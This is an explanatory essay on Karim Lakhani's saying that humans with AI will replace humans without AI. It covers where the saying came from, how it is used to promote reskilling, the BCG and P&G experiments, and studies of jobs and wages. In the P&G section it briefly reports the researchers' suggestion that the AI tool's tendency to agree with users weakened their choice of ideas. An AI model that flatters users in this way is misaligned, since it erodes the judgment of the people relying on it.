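# Karim Lakhani's claim that humans with AI will replace humans without AI

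## What Lakhani said and where the sentence came from

Karim Lakhani, a professor at Harvard Business School, predicted in an August 2023 interview with *Harvard Business Review* that "AI won't replace humans, but humans with AI will replace humans without AI." Versions of the sentence have since become a common argument for reskilling, or teaching workers to use AI so that they stay employable. Lakhani studies how digital technology changes companies. He wrote *Competing in the Age of AI* (2020) with his Harvard colleague Marco Iansiti, and he was then co-chair of Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, now the Harvard Business School AI Institute, when he gave the interview.

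In 2022, Lakhani credited the sentence to someone else and added a reservation that is missing from the headline of the 2023 interview.

### The argument of the 2023 interview

Lakhani began his argument by telling his interviewer, Adi Ignatius, that the internet had drastically lowered the cost of sending information and that AI would lower the cost of cognition. He was talking about generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content on request. "Cognition" here roughly covers the reading, drafting and analysis that companies pay educated people to do.

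Lakhani expected cheap cognition to change what customers would put up with, as cheap information had. In *A New Fear*, Murrell (2023) relays his point that the big technology companies have already set the standard, so people expect an Uber within minutes and an instant answer to a disputed Amazon transaction. A company that cannot keep up loses those customers. So most companies have no real choice about adopting AI, as the law firm Foley & Lardner put it in a list of highlights from the interview. Lakhani also compared AI to accounting, which every MBA student takes because everyone in business has to understand it.

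Lakhani roughly estimated that technology makes up about 30% of the challenge and organization the other 70%. He therefore recommended that companies set up sandboxes (protected settings for trying out tools) and run bootcamps for everybody, including staff with no technical role. Employees would get the tools and find uses for them, and management would rank those uses and put the best into practice. In the HBS AI Institute's *AI Won’t Replace Humans*, a short notice of the interview, he adds that managing change is no longer an optional skill.

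Nearly all of this is advice to executives about competition between companies. The sentence about humans replacing humans extends the argument to workers, which needs more support than the interview's reasoning provides. If a bank that uses AI takes customers from one that doesn't, staff at the second bank may lose their jobs even if they use AI every day. The first bank may end up with more staff or fewer, depending on how much work the new customers bring and how much of it the software does.

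Even so, readers have often taken the sentence as reassurance. *Tech Experts Explain That It’s Other Humans (Not AI) That May Replace*, a GOBankingRates article for a general audience, begins its argument that nobody needs to prepare for massive layoffs with Lakhani's words. Murrell was more cautious and wrote that the professor reassures us "(sort of)".

### The "asterisk" of 2022

The reservation comes from *How AI Destroys Businesses… and Creates New Ones*, a podcast Lakhani recorded in 2022 for the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures. At the end, the host, Kara Miller, asked him whether AI would change employment in the United States. He said that he was not a macroeconomist and that his answer was speculation. Then he quoted a saying he liked, which he attributed to Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington: "Machines won't replace humans, but humans with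 machines will replace humans without machines."

Lakhani concluded that the country had to educate its workforce and think of AI as a complement to people rather than a substitute. But he expected some substitution too, and said his asterisk to the quotation was "and maybe we'll need fewer of those humans." He said without hedging that there would be displacement and that people would need retraining, across the whole society and economy rather than in one class of worker.

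Three terms help in reading that answer. Automation is AI doing a task in place of a person. Augmentation is AI helping a person do a task better or faster. Displacement is the loss of jobs or hiring because the same work needs fewer people. The asterisk matters because augmentation can also lead to displacement. If augmented workers each get more done, an employer may need fewer of them.

Lakhani's own example was hotel room service. Hotels could not find enough staff in 2022, during the Great Resignation. He also expected the US labor force to shrink over the longer term. A hotel that cannot hire brings in a robot. Once robots can do room service, he said, those jobs are "gone for sure", but somebody has to build the robots, maintain them and update their software. He said such new occupations are very hard to foresee and that economists' models of employment handle them badly. Earlier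 in the conversation, he had pointed to social media influencers and the advertising technology business, neither of which offered careers twenty years before.

The example fits the saying poorly, because a machine takes over the waiter's task and the new work goes to what Lakhani himself called a new type of worker, not to a waiter who uses AI. Whether the former waiter could become a robot technician is a separate question that depends heavily on society-wide retraining. The example is also reassuring largely because of the labor shortage, which means the robot fills a vacancy. In a slack labor market, the same robot might put someone out of work.

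Other parts of the podcast support this. Lakhani described Amazon as a company with 600 million products, where managers set the guidelines and watch for anomalies while machines make the day-to-day pricing decisions. He said that serving that scale by traditional means would take half of America. No company could ever have filled those jobs, so the example is evidence of how much a few people can do with machines, rather than of layoffs. He also observed that Instagram, not the rival film maker Fujifilm, brought down Kodak. If competition usually works that way, a worker who avoids AI may be threatened less by a colleague who uses it than by a business where the worker's job doesn't exist.

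### Domingos, Langlotz and an older pattern

It is unclear whether Domingos ever used the exact words that Lakhani quotes, but he expresses a similar idea in *The Master Algorithm*, his 2015 book on machine learning for general readers. He advises people to ask which parts of their job a learning algorithm can and cannot do, and how they might use one to do the job better. "The computer is your tool, not your adversary," he writes, and he argues that the future belongs to those who can combine their own expertise with what algorithms do best.

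He did not think this would protect everyone. Worrall (2015), in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Revolutionize Our Lives*, quotes him as saying that doctors and lawyers are much easier to automate than street sweepers, because routine mental work is easy for a machine. He counted much of medical diagnosis as routine. Physical work and anything that needs common sense are hard for machines. Researchers would now call medicine and law exposed occupations, meaning that AI can do or speed up many of their tasks.

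Domingos also expected the partnership between people and machines to be temporary. In remarks to the *Seattle Times*, reproduced on his department's news site (UW CSE, 2016), he said that over the next five to twenty years some occupations would disappear, many others would appear, and humans and computers would team up. But he also expected that "in our lifetime" computers and robots would do everything better than people. He thought a country where only a quarter of people work could be a great thing if they had a guaranteed income. On this view, the saying that Lakhani borrowed describes a phase, because employers gain nothing from pairing a human with a machine once machines do everything better alone.

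Less than three years later, Domingos was much more cautious about that endpoint. In September 2018 he wrote in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Will Serve Humans, Not Enslave Them* that the day when AI can carry out every human task is "still very distant, if it ever comes". He also anticipated Lakhani's argument about cognition, writing that machine learning's main effect will be to greatly lower the cost of intelligence. When intelligence is cheaper, more uses of it become worth paying for, and those uses create new jobs and let the same amount of human labor accomplish more. His precedent was farming, which employed most Americans two hundred years ago. Machines replaced almost all of those workers without causing mass unemployment. This is a reply of sorts to Lakhani's asterisk, though it concerns the economy as a whole and offers little to any particular farmer.

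The pattern of the sentence is older than the book. In the World Bank's *Will technology replace teachers?*, the education specialist Michael Trucano wrote that technology will not replace teachers, but that "teachers who use technology will replace those who do not." He was writing not long after a 2014 lecture by the journalist Walter Isaacson, which he calls recent. Trucano had worked on school technology in dozens of countries, and it had not made teachers less central in any of them. More than a few policymakers, and many more businessmen, had told him they hoped computers would replace teachers, and one remarked that computers don't have unions, but he based his prediction on what the machines of the time could do in a classroom.

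Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, wrote the best-known medical version of the sentence. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Langlotz (2019), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?*, called the question in his title the wrong one and ended with his own answer: "Radiologists who use AI will replace radiologists who don't."

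He pointed out that when MRI scanners arrived, some people expected the images to be so clear that family doctors could read them. But the machines needed careful configuration and somebody had to tell real abnormalities from artifacts, so radiologists learned the necessary physics. He also stressed rare diseases. A catalog of radiology terms lists nearly 20,000 for disorders and imaging observations, while the AI systems of 2019 typically identified one or a few diseases. And he cited studies in which doctors working with software did better than either alone.

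His evidence supports his closing line less than he acknowledges. In the same editorial he describes computer-aided detection, an earlier kind of AI for finding breast cancer on mammograms. Radiologists bought many of these systems, encouraged by extra insurance payments, but later research found no appreciable effect on their accuracy, so using AI gave them no visible advantage in reading scans. The argument from rare diseases depends on how narrow the software was at the time, and later software could be broader.

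On jobs, Langlotz went further than Lakhani later would, and wrote of a "mirage" of job displacement. His main example was bank tellers. The United States had 60,000 cash machines and 485,000 tellers in 1985, and 352,000 machines and 527,000 tellers in 2002. The government counted 600,500 tellers in 2008 and projected 638,000 for 2018. The counts through 2008 show that an occupation can grow for years after a machine takes over its most familiar task, but not that it always will. Langlotz, Lakhani and Domingos used nearly the same sentence but had quite different expectations about employment. Langlotz thought the danger overblown, Lakhani suspected that fewer people might be needed, and Domingos for a time expected most people eventually to stop working.

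### What Lakhani has said since

In 2023 Lakhani had argued that AI would lower the cost of cognition. In 2025 he went further, telling an interviewer in a conversation that Microsoft published that "the marginal cost of expertise is going to zero." Marginal cost here means the cost of one more piece of expert advice or analysis. He compared the change to what happened with video calls. Thirty years ago each participant would have needed a camera operator, a sound operator and a satellite truck, and today people join without giving it any thought.

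The comparison supports both the hopeful and the gloomy reading of his claim, because the number of video calls grew enormously but a call no longer needs a camera crew. Lakhani described companies as bundles of expertise in finance, marketing, research and so on, and concluded that as expertise gets cheaper, companies can reinvent what they do and what each role involves. He pointed to an experiment at Procter & Gamble in which individuals with AI produced ideas as good as those of teams without it. His advice to executives had hardly changed and still included the split of 30% technology and 70% organization, but he now also wanted them to build their own AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little or no human direction. He acknowledged that he was not good at predicting the future.

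By February 2026, Lakhani was unhappy with the common question that his best-known sentence had seemed to answer, whether generative AI will replace human expertise or merely assist it. In *When AI Is Smart, When It Is Wrong, and When It Replaces*, the abstract of a talk at Harvard, Lakhani (2026) calls that framing "incomplete". He drew on two field experiments with highly skilled professionals, which showed what he calls a jagged frontier, an uneven boundary between tasks AI does well and tasks that look about as difficult but that it does badly. AI sped up and improved many kinds of work, but on others it led people into errors and overreliance. It also let individuals perform at the level of traditional teams, though it still failed at judgment and selection. He called it unsettling that AI can make individuals more productive, "teams less necessary, and mistakes harder to detect."

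None of this retracts the 2023 sentence, but it raises doubts about both halves. If AI misleads its users on some tasks, people with AI will not beat people without it everywhere. If one person can do what used to take a team, an employer can either run more projects or employ fewer people. The abstract leaves that choice open, which is very close to the asterisk of 2022.

### Three claims in one sentence

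The sentence makes two assertions, and people who use it to promote training usually add a third. They need different evidence.

1. AI users will outcompete non-users, where a user is a worker who uses AI tools on the job. This is a comparison between workers, and it depends on augmentation. Researchers can test part of it directly, by giving AI to some people and not to others and comparing the work. Better work does not by itself amount to replacement, though. An employer also has to notice the difference and hire, promote or dismiss people because of it.

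2. AI will not replace humans. This can mean that AI will not replace all of them, or that it will not replace many. The "not all" reading is very hard to refute, since it would hold even if nine jobs in ten disappeared. The "not many" reading is a real forecast about employment, and it is the one that reassures people. Lakhani's remarks about room service show that he never meant "none", and his asterisk leaves "not many" in doubt.

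3. A worker who learns to use AI is therefore safe. Lakhani's sentence contains no such promise, and the inference fails even if AI users beat non-users every time. The number of workers an employer needs is roughly the amount of work demanded divided by the output of each worker. Take ten analysts who all learn to use AI and all double their output. If demand for their analyses doubles as well, all ten keep their jobs. If demand stays where it was, five of them are surplus, and every one of those five is a human with AI.

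## Reskilling and the evidence that AI users outperform non-users

Richard Baldwin, an economist at the Graduate Institute in Geneva, made the same prediction at a summit in May 2023, three months before Lakhani's interview. He said that AI won't take your job and that "it's someone using AI who will take your job." In the World Economic Forum's press release, *Growth Summit 2023* (2023), his remark appears between a call for "significant investment in skills" and a quotation from a discussion of reskilling. Baldwin said in Business Insider's *This phrase about AI not taking your job sounds smart* (2024) that he wasn't sure he had coined the phrase. He compared AI to a lawn mower or a power drill, which makes a job easier but still needs somebody to hold it.

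### From forecast to career advice

Lakhani's claim appeals to people who promote training because a worker who fears losing a job to a colleague with AI can learn to use it too, while a worker can do little about software that takes over the whole job.

The figures the Forum released for the same summit were less encouraging. The Innovator's *Key Takeaways From The World Economic Forum's Growth Summit* reports a forecast of 69 million jobs created and 83 million eliminated by 2027, a net loss of 14 million from all causes, not only AI. Six in ten workers would need training before 2027, but only half had adequate access to it. So even if Baldwin was right about the threat, many workers would have had trouble acting on the advice.

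IBM used the sentence in August 2023, the month of Lakhani's interview, according to HR Brew's *Technically HR* (2023). It appears as a heading near the start of the IBM Institute for Business Value's *Augmented work for an automated, AI-driven world*, a report that also advertises IBM's consulting services. IBM surveyed 3,000 senior executives in 28 countries, who estimated that 40% of their workforce would need to reskill within three years because of AI and automation. IBM applied that percentage to the global workforce and arrived at 1.4 billion people, but executives' estimates for their own companies are a poor guide to how fast AI will reach small farms and market stalls.

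The rest of the report gives weak support to AI training specifically. Executives surveyed by IBM ranked time management, teamwork and communication as the most important skills, and put basic computer skills near the bottom. Companies that saw skills as the key to transformation also tended to do worse than those that concentrated on reorganizing their work. These findings rely on executives' ratings of their own companies, so they can't establish cause and effect, but they fit Lakhani's view that most of the challenge is organizational.

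Business Insider, citing IBM's marketing chief, reported that IBM's personnel department shrank from 800 people to 60 because the company could automate repetitive tasks. This example fits Lakhani's claim poorly, because in that account software, rather than colleagues with better AI skills, took over the work.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips that AI runs on, has probably done more than anyone to spread the claim since then. In the Milken Institute's *A New Innovation Economy* (2025), a transcript of a conference conversation, he calls it "unquestionable" that people will lose their jobs to somebody who uses AI rather than to AI. He also said that some jobs would be lost and others created, and recommended that "100 percent" of people use the technology. Nvidia gains if people follow this advice, though that doesn't make it bad advice. Huang was still making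 the argument in April 2026, when Fortune reported it in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says you won’t lose your job to AI* (Angelo, 2026).

But Huang also told the Milken audience that AI is among the easiest technologies to use in history, and that anyone who doesn't know how to program it can ask it how. If he is right, workers need very little training, and knowing how to use AI won't give anyone an advantage for long.

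Governments have taken up the training even where they don't repeat Lakhani's slogan. In February 2026 Lord Leong, speaking for the British government, said it was committed to equipping 10 million workers with essential AI skills, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI: Labour Market Changes Debate* (2026). In October 2026 Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who co-founded the online course company Coursera, said that mass job losses were unlikely and that AI would create opportunities if workers reskill, according to the news agency IANS's *AI unlikely to cause mass job losses, reskilling will create opportunities* (2026). That condition makes the good outcome depend on what workers do.

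Freese (2026), in *AI did not take your job*, criticizes the popular slogan that people who use AI will replace those who don't, though she doesn't mention Lakhani. She argues that an employer decides to replace somebody, but the slogan gives the worker a colleague to blame. It also makes it seem that parents with care duties, or exhausted workers who don't have another ten hours a week to study, have failed. Freese accepts that learning the tools can be entirely rational for an individual. Her objection leaves open whether AI users will outcompete non-users.

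### The consultants at BCG

Lakhani co-authored two of the best-known experiments on whether AI users do better work. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports the earlier one, conducted in 2023 at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) with 758 consultants, about 7% of the firm's consulting staff. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI, with the language model GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after short training in how to prompt it.

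About half of the consultants worked on 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, all related to inventing a new shoe for a neglected market, from brainstorming to writing a press release. Ethan Mollick, another co-author, reported in *Centaurs and Cyborgs*, a post in his newsletter One Useful Thing, that consultants with AI finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality. People still often quote the 40%, although the published paper puts the gain in quality at 30% to 34%. Weaker consultants gained most. In the 2023 version of the paper, those who had scored below average on a test task improved by 43%, and those above average by 17%.

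The other half got a problem that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. The consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. Among consultants working without AI, 84.5% got it right, about 19 percentage points more than among those with AI.

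Prompt training lowered the share of consultants with GPT-4 who got that task right from about 70% to about 60%. The trained and untrained groups each had roughly 125 people, so the size of the gap is uncertain. On the shoe tasks, training slightly raised the gain in quality, from about 38% to about 42% in the 2023 version.

This is probably the most relevant result in either experiment for reskilling, because it concerns a short course of the sort employers can easily buy. The course taught people to get more out of the tool, but on the brand problem they needed to notice that the tool was wrong, and the training may have made them trust it more. In a commentary on the study, Lakhani's institute, the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, now calls for training people instead "to exercise judgment rather than outsource it" and warns that polished output is not the same as sound reasoning.

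The warning has a basis in the data. Graders rated the written recommendations of AI users more highly than those of non-users, even when the recommendations were wrong. A manager who judges by the quality of the memo might therefore promote an AI user over a colleague who had the right answer, as the slogan predicts, even though the AI user had not done better work.

Lakhani said in a talk that performance on such tasks "drops and drops dramatically", according to a summary in the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Getting Ahead of the Curve*. BCG warned of "significant value destruction" in its own account of the experiment.

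We can't tell from the experiment how often consultants meet such tasks in a normal week, because the researchers chose this one deliberately. Consultants would be much better off with AI if they met one such task a year, but might not be if they met them daily. The boundary has also moved since 2023, and a current model may well solve the brand problem. People who use it still have to find out where the new boundary lies.

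### One person with AI against two without

The other experiment took place at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble (P&G) between May and July 2024. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) reports 776 participants, counting only people with complete surveys, while the journal version analyzes 791 of the 826 who took part. Lakhani said 758 in the conversation that Microsoft published, but that is the number of consultants in the BCG study.

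Participants worked alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side, as is normal at P&G in early product development. Participants spent a day on real problems from their own business units, such as baby care or grooming, and expert evaluators scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI.

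According to the journal version of *The Cybernetic Teammate*, average quality compared with people working alone without AI was as follows:

| Condition | Gain in standard deviations | Approximate gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Pair without AI | 0.24 | 6.3% |
| Individual with AI | 0.37 | 9.6% |
| Pair with AI | 0.39 | 10.2% |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. AI also helped participants outside their own specialty. Among people working alone without AI, researchers leaned toward technical ideas and commercial staff toward commercial ones, but this difference disappeared when they used AI.

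This is good evidence that individuals who use AI outperform those who don't, but the evidence for pairs is much weaker. Pairs with AI scored only about 0.15 standard deviations higher than pairs without it, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). AI may have helped most by providing what a human partner would otherwise have contributed. The paper's rough estimate is that this accounts for about 60% of the gain for people working alone.

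Pairs with AI had the highest share of top-ranked ideas. About 15% of their proposals reached the top tenth, compared with about 6% for people working alone without AI. But here too, the difference between pairs with and without AI was not statistically clear.

Participants had to come up with five ideas and choose one to develop, and AI users were worse at choosing. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with roughly 37% for participants with AI. The researchers suggest that AI's tendency to agree with users may have weakened their judgment. AI users still ended up with better proposals, because their ideas were better to begin with.

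The comparison between users and non-users also combines the effects of AI access and training, since everyone with AI had an hour of training in prompting and a list of recommended prompts. Only 38% of them used those prompts, and the others did just as well. This suggests that experienced professionals can work out much of the technique on their own, at least for a one-day task. It doesn't prove that the training was useless, because participants chose whether to use the list and had all attended the session.

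The study as a whole warrants some caution. Most of the partners didn't know each other and worked by video call for a single day, so an established team might have done better. P&G gave money to Lakhani's institute through gifts to Harvard Business School between 2023 and 2025, and paid him as a consultant in 2021 and 2022. The authors say they kept full intellectual independence, and they registered their design before collecting data.

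### From better work to somebody's job

Neither experiment measured hiring, pay or dismissals. If P&G replaced a pair with one person using AI, the teammate who left might use AI just as well as the one who stayed.

Some employers appear to select for AI use. Business Insider reported in 2024 that Steve Kaufer, a co-founder of the travel site Tripadvisor, said software engineers who hadn't experimented with AI tools usually didn't get the job. J.B. Miller, who runs the events company Empire Entertainment, asks all new hires which AI tools they use. These are two employers describing their own habits, and Kaufer was looking for curiosity more than skill. The same article cites a Morgan Stanley finding that people with several sources of income earned 21% more if they used generative AI to raise their productivity, but more ambitious or better-paid people could easily have taken up AI earlier,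 which would explain the difference.

A stronger test is to follow the pay of users and non-users in the same occupations over time. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) did this by linking surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records. It found no measurable effect of chatbot use on earnings or hours through 2024. This is evidence against the claim that users were already gaining an advantage, although two years is a short time and AI agents have become far more capable since. Employment figures for whole occupations can't show whether users do better, because they don't separate users from non-users.

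Evidence that AI training helps people get or keep jobs is scarcer still. The BCG and P&G experiments measured training's effect only on a day's work or less. To find out whether training protects employment, researchers would have to offer it to a random half of a large group of workers and track everyone's jobs and wages for several years. Until someone does, the case for mass reskilling rests mostly on plausibility, though training is often cheap and may well be useful.

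Any advantage AI users have over non-users also shrinks as the tools spread. David Autor, a labor economist at MIT, said in a January 2026 interview excerpted by Conversable Economist that at least half of workers already used AI in their jobs, many of them without their employer's knowledge. IBM's *Only 25% of workers are using AI* gives a much lower figure for 2026, based on a survey of chief executives, but it counts only regular use as part of the job. By either figure, AI use is now common enough that it won't set a worker apart everywhere.

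Miller compared AI skills to knowing how to use Excel or search the internet, and said he couldn't employ somebody who lacked them. The comparison is a good one, and it suggests how AI users might lose their advantage. An office worker who can't open a spreadsheet may struggle to find a job, but hardly anyone gets a raise for being able to. If AI skills become as common, many jobs will require them, but they will give applicants little advantage over others who have them too.

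Autor worries that when technology automates what an expert does, the expertise that employers pay for can lose much of its market value. A course in AI use may not fix that. Moving to a different occupation usually takes years of new education, so the change tends to happen between generations. He gave the example of translators, whose children may go into data science instead, which doesn't directly help the translators who lose their work.

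## How many jobs remain when everyone uses AI

Once every worker in an occupation uses AI, the number of jobs depends on how much more work customers want. Including prices makes the calculation for the ten analysts more exact.

Suppose ten workers all adopt AI and each produces 25% more. Each unit of output then takes 20% less labor, and if the employer passes the saving on to customers, the price falls by 20%. How much sales rise depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. At e = 0, they buy the same amount at any price. At e = 1, they spend the same amount as before, so they buy 25% more. In general, sales grow by a factor of 1.25^e. Because each worker produces 1.25 times as much, employment changes by a factor of 1.25^e / 1.25, or 1.25^(e−1).

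| Elasticity e | Rise in sales | Jobs left out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 8 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 8.9 |
| 1 | 25% | 10 |
| 1.5 | 40% | 11.2 |

In the first two rows, jobs disappear although all ten workers use AI, so learning to use it doesn't guarantee that a worker will keep their job. Refusing to use it would not have helped either, because a worker without AI costs the employer more per unit.

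Whether AI will replace few people or many depends on e, the elasticity of demand, and is still an open question. Lakhani's asterisk is in effect a guess that e is often below 1. It was probably well below 1 in farming, Domingos's example, because people eat only a little more when food gets cheaper.

The example assumes that wages, hours and quality stay the same, labor is the only cost, AI is free and the employer passes the whole saving on to buyers through lower prices. If the employer cuts the price by only 10% and keeps the rest of the saving, sales at e = 1.5 rise by 17%, which leaves 9.4 jobs instead of 11.2. If the employer keeps the whole saving, buyers have no reason to buy more, and eight jobs remain whatever e is.

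A company that uses AI to cut prices before its rivals do will take some of their customers, so it may well hire, and its managers may conclude that AI creates jobs. Once the rivals match its prices, the only extra work left comes from customers across the market buying more at the lower price.

Finally, the example assumes that nothing else changes demand and that the same occupation keeps doing the work. But other factors raised demand for radiologists, and people in other occupations took over the work of typists.

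### Radiologists

Radiology is the best evidence that a profession can adopt AI widely and keep growing. Ten years after Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, the shortage of radiologists persists, according to Matt Robinson's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (Chicago Booth Review, 2026). Radiology accounts for 1,041 of the 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices with US approval, according to a CNN article reposted by GRASP Lab as *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026).

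The United States had 38,306 practicing radiologists in 2022, about 12% more than in 2010, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*. The number per 100,000 people rose only slightly, from 11.1 to 11.5. That count ends just as generative AI arrived, but later figures also point to growth. Hospitals offered 1,449 training positions in 2025, up from 1,090 in 2010, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*, which covers the same research. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that radiology employment will grow 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

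Demand held up for several reasons that have little to do with AI. The population is aging, and older people get scans at two or more times the rate of everyone else, according to Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026). Emergency doctors order scans to protect themselves from lawsuits, or because they have no time for a full examination. Elizabeth Rula of the Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute, which studies radiology, also points to the growing number of scans ordered by non-physician staff. In Radiology Business' *Neiman Institute highlights key policy issues and solutions in radiology*, she says states that reduced malpractice risk had less imaging. Her institute was still describing rising use and workloads in an October press release, *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce* (Gonzalez, 2026).

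In the worked example, these causes increase demand at any given price. If e is 0.5, an outside increase in demand of about 12% is enough to keep all ten workers employed. Radiology shows that AI use and job growth can go together, but it doesn't show that cheaper scans caused the growth. An occupation without a similar outside increase in demand can't count on the same job growth.

AI may also have raised radiologists' output by much less than 25%. The tools mostly sort scans by urgency, sharpen images and help with reports, while physicians still make the diagnoses. If so, radiology doesn't yet show what happens to a profession when AI makes each member far more productive.

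Po-Hao Chen, a radiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, told CNN he worried that as AI improves, hospitals might be tempted to replace a specialist radiologist with a primary care doctor. In that case, a human with AI would still read the scans, but that person would not be a radiologist.

### Choudary on typists and session musicians

Sangeet Paul Choudary, a writer on business strategy, says typists lost their jobs in much this way. In *The many fallacies of 'AI won't take your job'* (April 2025), he attacks the version of Lakhani's claim popular on LinkedIn and at conferences as "true, but utterly useless."

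Typists once competed on speed and accuracy, because a single error could mean retyping a whole document. When word processors arrived, Choudary writes, typists assumed they could keep their jobs by learning to use them. But editing had become so easy that everyone else in the office could do their own typing, and typing no longer justified a full-time job. A typist with a word processor surely outperformed one without, but both lost out to managers who typed their own letters.

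This example refutes the promise of safety and shows a gap in the formula. An office can produce far more documents than before and employ no typists, so even strong demand for the output doesn't protect the occupation that used to supply it. The example is consistent with Lakhani's sentence, since humans with machines did replace other humans. It doesn't settle whether AI will replace few people or many, because one occupation can disappear while total employment grows. Choudary doesn't estimate how many of today's jobs resemble typing.

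He suggests that workers ask what scarcity they get paid for and whether AI removes it. For typists, that scarcity came from the high cost of changing a document. This is a better guide than the slogan, but calling the slogan "useless" still goes too far, because a worker whose employer expects AI skills has good reason to learn them.

Choudary also argues that workers may produce more without gaining anything. When every factory or freelancer has the same tools, productivity stops being an advantage, and the profit goes to whoever coordinates the work. In fast fashion, he says, companies like Shein, which decide what gets made and when, capture almost all the value of faster production, but he gives no figures. His argument is about who gets the money, which Lakhani's sentence doesn't address. It affects the number of jobs only indirectly. If a coordinator keeps the savings instead of cutting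 prices, it prevents the growth in demand that might have saved jobs.

He also argues that a job can survive while its pay falls. He writes that session musicians have more work than ever because streaming has multiplied the number of recordings, but that the rates no longer justify the effort. This doesn't contradict Lakhani's claim, since nobody has replaced the musicians, but it matters to anyone who takes "safe" to mean a decent living.

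The evidence on pay is mixed. Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo. They found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 in occupations that use AI heavily, but no detectable effect on employment. The decline was 24.3% for service workers, while top earners showed no significant effect. This pattern is strange for a technology that mainly does office work, though the end of the unusually large raises low-paid workers won after the pandemic may explain part of it.

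In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records and found nearly the reverse, with employment of young workers changing but not base pay. Base pay excludes bonuses and company shares, so they could have missed some pay cuts, but the two studies still differ considerably on how employers respond to AI.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

Erik Brynjolfsson and his two co-authors, all at Stanford, first released their study in August 2025 and revised it a year later. Their data come from the payroll company ADP and cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. They included only firms that stayed in the sample from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could take over. Then they compared employment in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, with employment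 in June 2026.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 is about 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employment in the whole sample grew by 6%, and by 4% even in the most exposed group, so the paper reports no sign of job losses across the economy. The lab's *Canaries dashboard* showed in October 2026 that the decline among young workers was still deepening.

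Employers produced this gap by hiring less. Young workers in exposed occupations left or lost their jobs less often than before, and the rate fell at least as much for them as for young workers in other occupations. The Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US saw a similar pattern in white-collar work generally. They estimate that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had followed its 2005 to 2019 trend (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The estimate assumes that trend would have continued, and the researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes of the shortfall.

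In these data, employers more often never open a job than take one away from a worker. That doesn't fit well with the usual picture of the claim, in which a worker loses a job to a colleague with better AI skills. Learning AI may help one applicant get ahead of another, but it doesn't create another vacancy. Payroll records don't show who uses AI, so nobody can tell from them whether the young people employers passed over lacked AI skills.

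One result does favor Lakhani's emphasis on augmentation. The Stanford team used data on how people use Anthropic's chatbot Claude to separate occupations where users mostly hand over whole tasks from those where they mostly work with it. The declines among young workers occurred in occupations where users mostly hand over whole tasks, while employment in the others was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. The team suggests that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained through practice. If so, a course in AI won't remove young workers' disadvantage.

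The researchers don't say that AI caused the gap, and there are good reasons to doubt that it did. Graduates tend to hold the jobs most exposed to AI. In the raw comparison, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The difference shrank to 9 points after accounting for the share of college graduates in each occupation, and to 8 after also accounting for interest rates and remote work, which is small enough that chance could explain it. But AI may well affect graduates because it is best at the kind of work they do, in which case adjusting for graduate share removes part of AI's effect.

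Timing also makes it harder to attribute the fall in hiring to AI. In *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Neale Mahoney and colleagues cite two papers that found hiring in exposed occupations began to fall before ChatGPT's release, after the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022. Brynjolfsson has replied that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, are the least exposed to AI (Lichtenberg 2026, *‘It’s not going away’*). The gap between more and less exposed occupations also kept growing long after rates peaked. In an earlier version of the study, with the fullest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically clear only in 2024, when AI was much better and more companies used it. Most plausibly, something else started the decline and AI has probably added to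 it since, though nobody has measured well by how much.

### Studies that find little or no effect

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the government's monthly household survey to study people aged 22 to 25 whose highest degree was a bachelor's and who were no longer studying. Fairlie and Wu most expected to see harm to employment in this group in the summer of 2026, but they found no significant rise in unemployment compared with earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people without a degree. Including graduates who wanted a job but had not been searching for one made the unemployment rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate showed no significant increase either.

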